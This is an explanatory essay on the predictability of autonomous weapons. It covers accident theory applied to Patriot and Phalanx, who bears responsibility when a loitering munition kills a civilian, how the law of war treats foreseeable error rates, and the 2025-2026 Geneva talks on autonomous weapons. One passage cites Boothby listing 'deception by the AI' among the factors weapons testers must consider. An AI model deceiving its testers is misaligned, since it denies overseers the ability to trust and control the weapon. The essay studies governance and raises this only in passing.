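In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will inevitably have accidents their designers did not foresee. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can affect each other in ways nobody has anticipated. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Perrow developed the theory after the Three Mile Island accident, in which several small faults combined. He thought extra safety devices could make matters worse, because each one adds new interactions.

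Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's original directive on autonomous weapons, applied this theory to such weapons in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He asked how much damage a weapon could do between the start of a failure and the moment when people regain control. A person who approves every shot may be able to stop after the first mistake, but an autonomous weapon can repeat the mistake until it runs out of ammunition or someone shuts it down. Every other weapon with the same software may be doing the same. If 60 batteries share a fault, each fires a missile at a friendly aircraft every five minutes, and headquarters takes ten minutes to stop them, they will have fired 120 missiles.

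Identical software can fail on every machine at once. In 2007 a group of American F-22 fighters lost their navigation systems together as they crossed the International Date Line and had to follow tanker aircraft back to Hawaii.

Perrow's theory fits the second Patriot accident very well. Commanders had added a safeguard that combined with the automatic mode and a false radar track in a way they had not expected. The theory fits the first accident less well, because earlier tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft. Hawley calls both accidents "normal" in Perrow's sense, but people had known of the danger for a decade and done too little about it.

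The 2003 war also qualifies Scharre's concern about whole fleets. About 60 batteries with similar software took part, and two of them shot down friendly aircraft. A shared fault causes harm only where the conditions that trigger it occur, which may be in one place or many. Human control worked only partly as Scharre hoped. Operators did not stop either shot, but their superiors prevented further ones by restricting the system.

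Systems with long safe records are harder to reconcile with the theory. The Phalanx acts just as fast as Patriot but is much simpler, so Perrow would expect it to have fewer surprising accidents. Hawley also points to nuclear submarines, aircraft carrier decks and air traffic control, where organisations have kept accidents rare despite great complexity. They rely on experienced people who constantly look for signs of trouble, and Hawley did not think the Army's Patriot units met that standard. Such people cannot intervene after launch if a munition is out of contact, so they have to exercise their caution when deciding whether to launch it.

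One weakness of the theory is that it gives no accident rate, so its supporters can say of any system with a clean record that its accident has not happened yet. It is more useful for comparing designs, where better AI could help or hurt. A learned recogniser makes a weapon more complex because nobody can list how it will respond to every scene. But if it identifies an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second from 100 kilometres away instead of 20, the crew have up to 400 seconds to react instead of 80. An army gets that benefit only if it gives the extra time to the crew instead of using it to fire sooner.

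### Gaps in the record

Militaries keep much of the evidence secret. The Defense Science Board published only a short summary of its Patriot review and classified the rest. The Phalanx and Patriot accidents are well known partly because the victims were American or allied, which led to formal inquiries. If a drone loses contact with its pilot and kills a farmer behind enemy lines, there may be no record anyone can examine.

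Even for well-documented failures, there is rarely a public count of how often the weapon was used. Nobody has published the number of drones Russia has launched like the one in Zaporizhzhia, so the three deaths could reflect a failure rate of one flight in ten or one in a thousand. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI in 2024, out of nearly two million that it built that year, but gives no count of their mistakes. Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* reported in November 2026 that AI weapons able to choose their own targets were still not in widespread use, though analysts believed that Russia had used them in Ukraine and the United States had used them in Iran.

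The largest gap in the public record concerns the most capable AI. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets so that the software will run on cheap chips. Some of the modules cost about $70, according to the Kyiv Independent, and the computer in the Russian drones costs a few hundred dollars. The record contains no confirmed attack in which a frontier model chose the target by itself, so it offers no direct evidence on how predictable a weapon would be if such a model planned its attacks.

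## Law and responsibility when a weapon acts unexpectedly

Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person depends partly on how predictable the weapon was, because we usually blame people only for harm they could have foreseen or prevented. Some philosophers conclude that a sufficiently unpredictable weapon could kill people without anyone being to blame. Lawyers start instead by asking what the commander should have expected before launching the weapon.

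### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's operator responsible for what it does, or its manufacturer if it was faulty. Matthias argued that this becomes unfair when a machine learns from experience, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can then predict or fully control its behaviour. He thought that giving up such machines was unrealistic, but that keeping them would create a responsibility gap, meaning harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible.

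In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow considered who could be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's actions. In his main example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned the army that the aircraft might choose wrong targets. He also thought it unfair to blame the commander, who ordered the mission but did not determine what the aircraft would attack. Punishing the aircraft, he argued, would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are not fully under their commanders' control but are too young to bear full blame.

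The argument has four steps:

1. A person is to blame for a death only if they could have foreseen it or controlled what caused it.
2. The more a weapon decides for itself, the less anyone can foresee or control what it does.
3. Some deaths will therefore be ones that nobody could have foreseen or controlled.
4. Nobody is to blame for those deaths.

Sparrow added that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes. If so, armies should not use weapons that leave nobody responsible.

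A single case makes the replies easier to judge. Suppose tests show that a loitering munition picks the wrong vehicle in 1% of its attacks. A commander who knows the error rate launches one to find and destroy military lorries on a supply road. It dives into a farmer's van and kills the driver, although the weapon did not malfunction and nobody disobeyed an order.

### Who answers for a known risk

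One reply is that the commander is responsible for knowingly taking the risk. The commander could not have known that the munition would hit this van, but did know that about one attack in a hundred would go wrong. Similarly, a motorist who drives with worn brakes cannot be excused on the grounds that they could not foresee which pedestrian the car would hit.

Mistakes become easier to foresee as the number of launches grows. If each launch has an independent 1% chance of a wrong attack, the chance of at least one is about 63% for a hundred launches (1 − 0.99^100) and more than 99% for five hundred. A general who orders five hundred launches can be almost sure that at least one attack will go wrong, even without knowing who will die.

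A commander can be responsible for a risk without having done wrong. The commander may be able to justify the launch if the lorries were carrying ammunition to the front and civilians rarely used the road, but probably not if it was market day. In the first case, the commander must answer for the farmer's death but may not deserve blame for it.

Sparrow anticipated this reply. Armies already hold officers responsible when a long-range weapon goes astray, but he thought this became less fair as weapons made more of their own decisions. His objection is weak for the munition, whose mistakes are all of one kind and happen at a known rate, but stronger for a planner. A commander who orders a planner to stop a convoy may know only that it sometimes does things nobody has thought of. That is a reason not to launch it, so ignorance is a poor excuse if it destroys a bridge with refugees on it. But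 it is hard to say how much blame someone deserves for taking a risk that nobody could estimate.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller gave a different reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). Engineers work to a tolerance, the failure rate that is acceptable given a product's costs and benefits. Nobody can guarantee that a bridge will never collapse, but a regulator can decide how small the chance must be. After a collapse, investigators can ask whether the tolerance was reasonable and whether the builders met it. They can therefore blame someone without showing that anyone should have foreseen that particular collapse.

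Suppose the army set a tolerance of 1% for the munition. If the manufacturer skipped the winter tests it had promised and the true winter error rate was 3%, the manufacturer is at fault. If the rate really was 1% but the army had no good reason to accept so many mistakes, the officials who set the tolerance are at fault. If the tolerance was reasonable and everyone kept to it, nobody is to blame for the farmer's death. Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths will have no culprit, because for them the crucial question is whether a weapon's risks are distributed fairly.

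Investigators cannot tell from a single death whether the munition met its tolerance, because a weapon with a 1% error rate and one with a 3% rate can both hit a van by mistake on their first attack. Over 1,000 attacks, the first would make about ten mistakes and the second about thirty, so investigators could tell them apart, but only if they had a reliable record of what each munition hit.

The comparison with bridges also fails when we consider who bears the risk. Unlike drivers, who benefit from a bridge and may have some say in how the government regulates it, the farmer gained nothing from a foreign army's munition and had no say in its tolerance. Simpson and Müller's fairness test partly addresses this, since an army that protected its own soldiers by shifting danger onto civilians would fail it.

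Bogosian and Heller argue that people in the chain of design and command can share responsibility. In the artillery strike that Bogosian describes, several people each do part of the work, and investigators can ask whose part went wrong. For an autonomous weapon, the chain also includes the developers, testers and officials who approved it. Heller proposes settling the important decisions before the fighting starts, which should make it easier to find out who made each one.

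An inquiry into the farmer's death might find that the developers used few pictures of civilian vans, that the testers noted this in an appendix, that a staff officer then extended the search area, and that the commander launched the munition without reading the appendix. The army could hold each of them responsible for their part. But each may have acted reasonably on what the others told them, as can happen when an accident has several causes, as the second Patriot shooting did. Sharing responsibility works best when someone has a duty to check the whole system. Otherwise, each person's share may be too small to justify blaming anyone.

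Together, these replies largely close the gap for a weapon with a known error rate in familiar conditions. They do less for failures that no test revealed and nobody had reason to suspect. Ordinary weapons also cause deaths through such failures, for example when a bomb's guidance fails without warning. AI that is only better at recognising targets need not make these deaths more common, but AI that plans how to carry out a broad task might.

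### What the law requires a commander to foresee

The law of war does not require a commander to predict every strike. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the treaty but accepts the basic principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The protocol also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. It sets no maximum error rate. A munition that picks the wrong vehicle in 1% of attacks is more discriminating than much unguided artillery, so the farmer's death does not by itself make the attack indiscriminate. Launching the same munition over a busy motorway might be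 indiscriminate, because a much larger share of its attacks could then hit civilians.

The proportionality rule prohibits an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. If 1% of launches lead to a wrong attack, and each wrong attack kills two civilians on average, the commander should expect 0.02 civilian deaths from one launch and two from a hundred. Whether that is excessive depends on the military value of destroying the lorries, and the law provides no formula for the comparison.

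It is also unclear whether this calculation should include the farmer. Proportionality concerns incidental harm, such as the death of someone standing near a lorry, but the munition mistook the van for its target. If lawyers treat the whole launch as one attack on the supply column, the commander can count likely mistakes as part of the expected harm. If they treat each dive as a separate attack, the munition attacked a civilian, and the main question is whether people took enough care to prevent it.

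The duty to take precautions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancel an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. If a munition will be out of radio contact, its users have to take most of these precautions before launch. They might watch the road for civilian traffic, wait until a nearby market closes, or shorten the munition's search. If a drone with a human pilot could have done the same job with less danger to civilians, the commander may have to justify not using one.

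Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that reviewers need to consider only the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon, but a change in those circumstances calls for new legal advice. Commanders may assume that a weapon their state issues is lawful within the limits set by the review. If the review covered only country roads, a commander who launched the munition over a town could not rely on that assumption.

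Boothby argues that testers of AI systems will need a complete list of the factors that can cause errors, including bias, enemy hacking and deception by the AI. They could never be sure the list was complete, because a learned system can fail in ways nobody has thought of.

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander can also be criminally responsible for crimes by subordinates if the commander knew or "should have known" about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The rule does not fit autonomous weapons well, because a munition is not a subordinate and cannot have the criminal intent that a war crime requires. It could apply to a colonel who should have known that junior officers were deliberately using the munition against civilians, but not to a captain merely because a munition the captain launched hit the wrong target.

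The criminal guilt of the person who launches the weapon depends on that person's own state of mind. The statute punishes those who intentionally attack civilians. It generally treats people as intending a result if they know it will happen in the ordinary course of events, and a 1% chance of a wrong attack falls far short of that. Some wrong attacks are almost certain over 1,000 launches, but the same is true of bombs and shells, and prosecutors do not treat every stray bomb as a war crime.

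The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a broader standard. In the 2003 Galić case, about the siege of Sarajevo, its judges accepted that recklessness could be enough. By that standard, a commander who knew that the munition often attacked vans in fog but still launched it in fog near civilians might be guilty.

A reasonable and honest mistake is unlikely to be a crime, whether a person or a machine makes it. No court tried the crew of the USS Vincennes for shooting down an Iranian airliner. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability. Such payments can compensate families even when no one has committed a crime, but they may give individual officers little extra reason to be careful.

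### Whether a known error rate is enough

Boothby asks whether good test results can justify using a system whose workings nobody can explain. Such a system might reach the right answers for the wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. For example, the munition's recogniser might have learned to associate military lorries with mud. It would do well in tests where only the army's lorries were muddy, but badly in a farming district after rain. The 1% error rate would be accurate for the tests, but the commander could not rely on it in that district.

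Boothby expects states to treat trust in AI as a matter of degree, and to require more or less of it depending on what the system does and how serious its mistakes would be. He suggests that a decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten on a scale from zero to ten, while other uses of force would probably need a high or very high score. Governments would set the threshold for each type of system, and testers would check whether a weapon reached it.

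Such a threshold would be hard to set. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues point out in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that predictability is a spectrum, so it is hard to separate predictable weapons from unpredictable ones. The same weapon can also meet a threshold in one place and miss it in another. If the limit were 1%, a munition that erred in 0.5% of attacks in the desert and 3% in towns would pass only in the desert.

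Blanchard and colleagues propose judging a weapon by its overall risk, using a method adapted from climate science. They consider the hazard, who and what is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people and things are, and what measures exist to reduce the harm. They also ask how good the evidence is for each estimate.

The 1% figure does not show how much testing it is based on. Testers may have seen 300 mistakes in 30,000 realistic trials, or one mistake in 100. With only 100 trials, they could not rule out a true rate of nearly 5%. The figure also does not reflect the size of the warhead or the number of people nearby. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a highly unpredictable weapon might sometimes be acceptable if it could do very little harm.

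Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Blanchard and colleagues want a forum with many kinds of participants to decide, but they acknowledge that it is hard to say whose views should count internationally. The army launching the munition and the farmers living beside the road would probably choose different limits.

People also disagree about whether an error rate should come with an explanation of how the system works. Nathan Wood argues in *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024) that explainability matters less for military AI than many institutions assume. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and most of the rest use AI simple enough to explain easily. Wood thinks explanations of opaque systems mainly help the engineers who design and repair those systems, while the people who use them in combat benefit more from good training and from learning how to work with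 the machine.

This seems right about the moment of launch. A warning that the recogniser confuses vans with lorries at dusk would help the commander, but a detailed account of how it turns an image into a score would not help much. However, to write that warning, an engineer has to understand the system, or at least test it, well enough to discover the problem. Explanations also matter after a mistake. Boothby notes that people can understand human errors and learn from them, but may be unable to find out in time what went wrong in an AI system. If the army cannot work out why the munition hit the van, it has to choose between withdrawing the weapon, restricting it by guesswork and accepting that the mistake may happen again.

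### Positions on regulation

In 2021, the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", in a passage that Blanchard and colleagues quote. This is one of two separate bans it wants. The proposal covers how people use a weapon as well as its design, so the same munition could be legal over an empty road but illegal over a town. The ban would be difficult to apply because "sufficiently" is hard to define.

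The other ban would cover autonomous weapons that target people, even predictable ones. The ICRC says in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that it can hardly imagine a realistic combat situation in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks. It is concerned about civilians and about soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Armies could still use autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships.

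The United States has no ban of either kind. The 2023 version of its directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires realistic testing, legal reviews and, for many weapons, approval by senior officials. A weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further instructions. These rules require considerable predictability, but they are national policy, so the government can change or waive them. They may not survive the revision that President Trump ordered in June 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the US prefers voluntary standards to new treaty prohibitions.

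Russia says the existing law of war is enough. Its delegate saw no convincing case for further restrictions or prohibitions, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate agreed that people must control these weapons, but wanted each state to decide how. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war.

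China's position is less clear. At the same meeting, its delegate supported developing rules on new weapons technology, provided that states agreed on them by consensus. In a 2022 working paper, China distinguished acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones and listed five basic characteristics of the unacceptable kind: they are lethal, operate without human control for their entire task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The last characteristic directly concerns predictability. But if a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, few weapons that an army would want meet the definition, and any weapon that can be switched off is acceptable however unpredictable it is.

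### What the Geneva text says about predictability

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. An expert group open to all member states spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group adopts texts by consensus, so any member can block a text.

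The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text*, covered much of the meaning of "predictable" without using the word. It would have prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Those responsible for using a weapon would have to be able to anticipate and control its effects, including through limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks. States would also review changes that significantly affected how a weapon identified, selected or engaged targets.

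A July 2026 draft was more explicit. According to the ICRC, it required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". But on 3 September the group's chair acknowledged that some governments said terms in this part of the draft had no agreed meaning in the law of war (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, another automatic transcript). The chair tried to keep the paragraph by adding clarifications.

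The next day, the group adopted a final report that does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The organisation blames Russia, the United States and other states for weakening the report. The closest remaining requirement, as the chair described it when presenting the report, is that a weapon's use and "anticipated effects" in different circumstances "can be understood". This is a weaker standard than predictability, because a user could understand that a munition sometimes attacks vans without knowing how often.

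The final report also defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology "operating together", which could complicate weapons reviews. Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that a military network might combine different sensors, computers and weapons for each attack. Lawyers might then be unable to tell in advance which combination to review.

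Even these provisions are not binding. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, accepted the text on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations. A United Nations transcript of 4 September records Turkey's view that each state should conduct weapons reviews according to its own existing duties.

On 21 November 2026, the convention's member states decided against starting treaty negotiations. They gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be legally binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules, but the decision required consensus. JURIST reports that the Swiss president of the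 conference called the decision a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted it.

The next draft could bring predictability back. Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) summarises law professor Rain Liivoja's advice that any agreement should spell out what predictability requires. For example, an agreement could require the person launching a weapon to know what kinds of target it will attack, the most attacks it can make, and its likely error rate in that mission's conditions. This would give the people who killed the farmer a clearer duty than a general demand for "adequately predictable" weapons. States would still have to agree on an acceptable error rate and on how to check it without revealing military secrets.

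### Objections that would survive perfect predictability

If a commander knew exactly how a weapon would treat every person and object it might encounter, the responsibility gap would close, because the commander could no longer say that the weapon's behavior was unforeseeable. The commander still would not know, however, who was going to enter the area.

Most of the ICRC's case against weapons that target people would remain even if the weapons were predictable. A weapon might predictably attack everyone with a rifle, including soldiers trying to surrender. Its commander could foresee this and would have a duty not to launch it where soldiers might surrender, but the weapon still couldn't recognise a surrender. The ICRC raises a similar problem with objects. A civilian bus is a military objective while it carries troops and becomes civilian again when they get off. A commander could know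 that the weapon would attack the bus, but not whether the troops would still be aboard.

Another objection is that a machine should not decide to kill people, however accurate it is. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over humans because they lack both morality and mortality. A defender could reply that the commander of a perfectly predictable weapon has already made the decision by choosing its targeting rule. But that decision covers only a category, such as armed men in a certain valley, and the commander has not considered the particular man who dies. A gunner shelling a trench often has not considered the particular people he kills either, so those who object need to explain why this counts more heavily against machines.

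The ICRC is also concerned that autonomous weapons will spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Human rights law allows the police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, which requires judging each situation as it develops. Greater predictability could make misuse easier, because a government that wanted to shoot protesters would find a weapon more useful if it did exactly what its operators expected.
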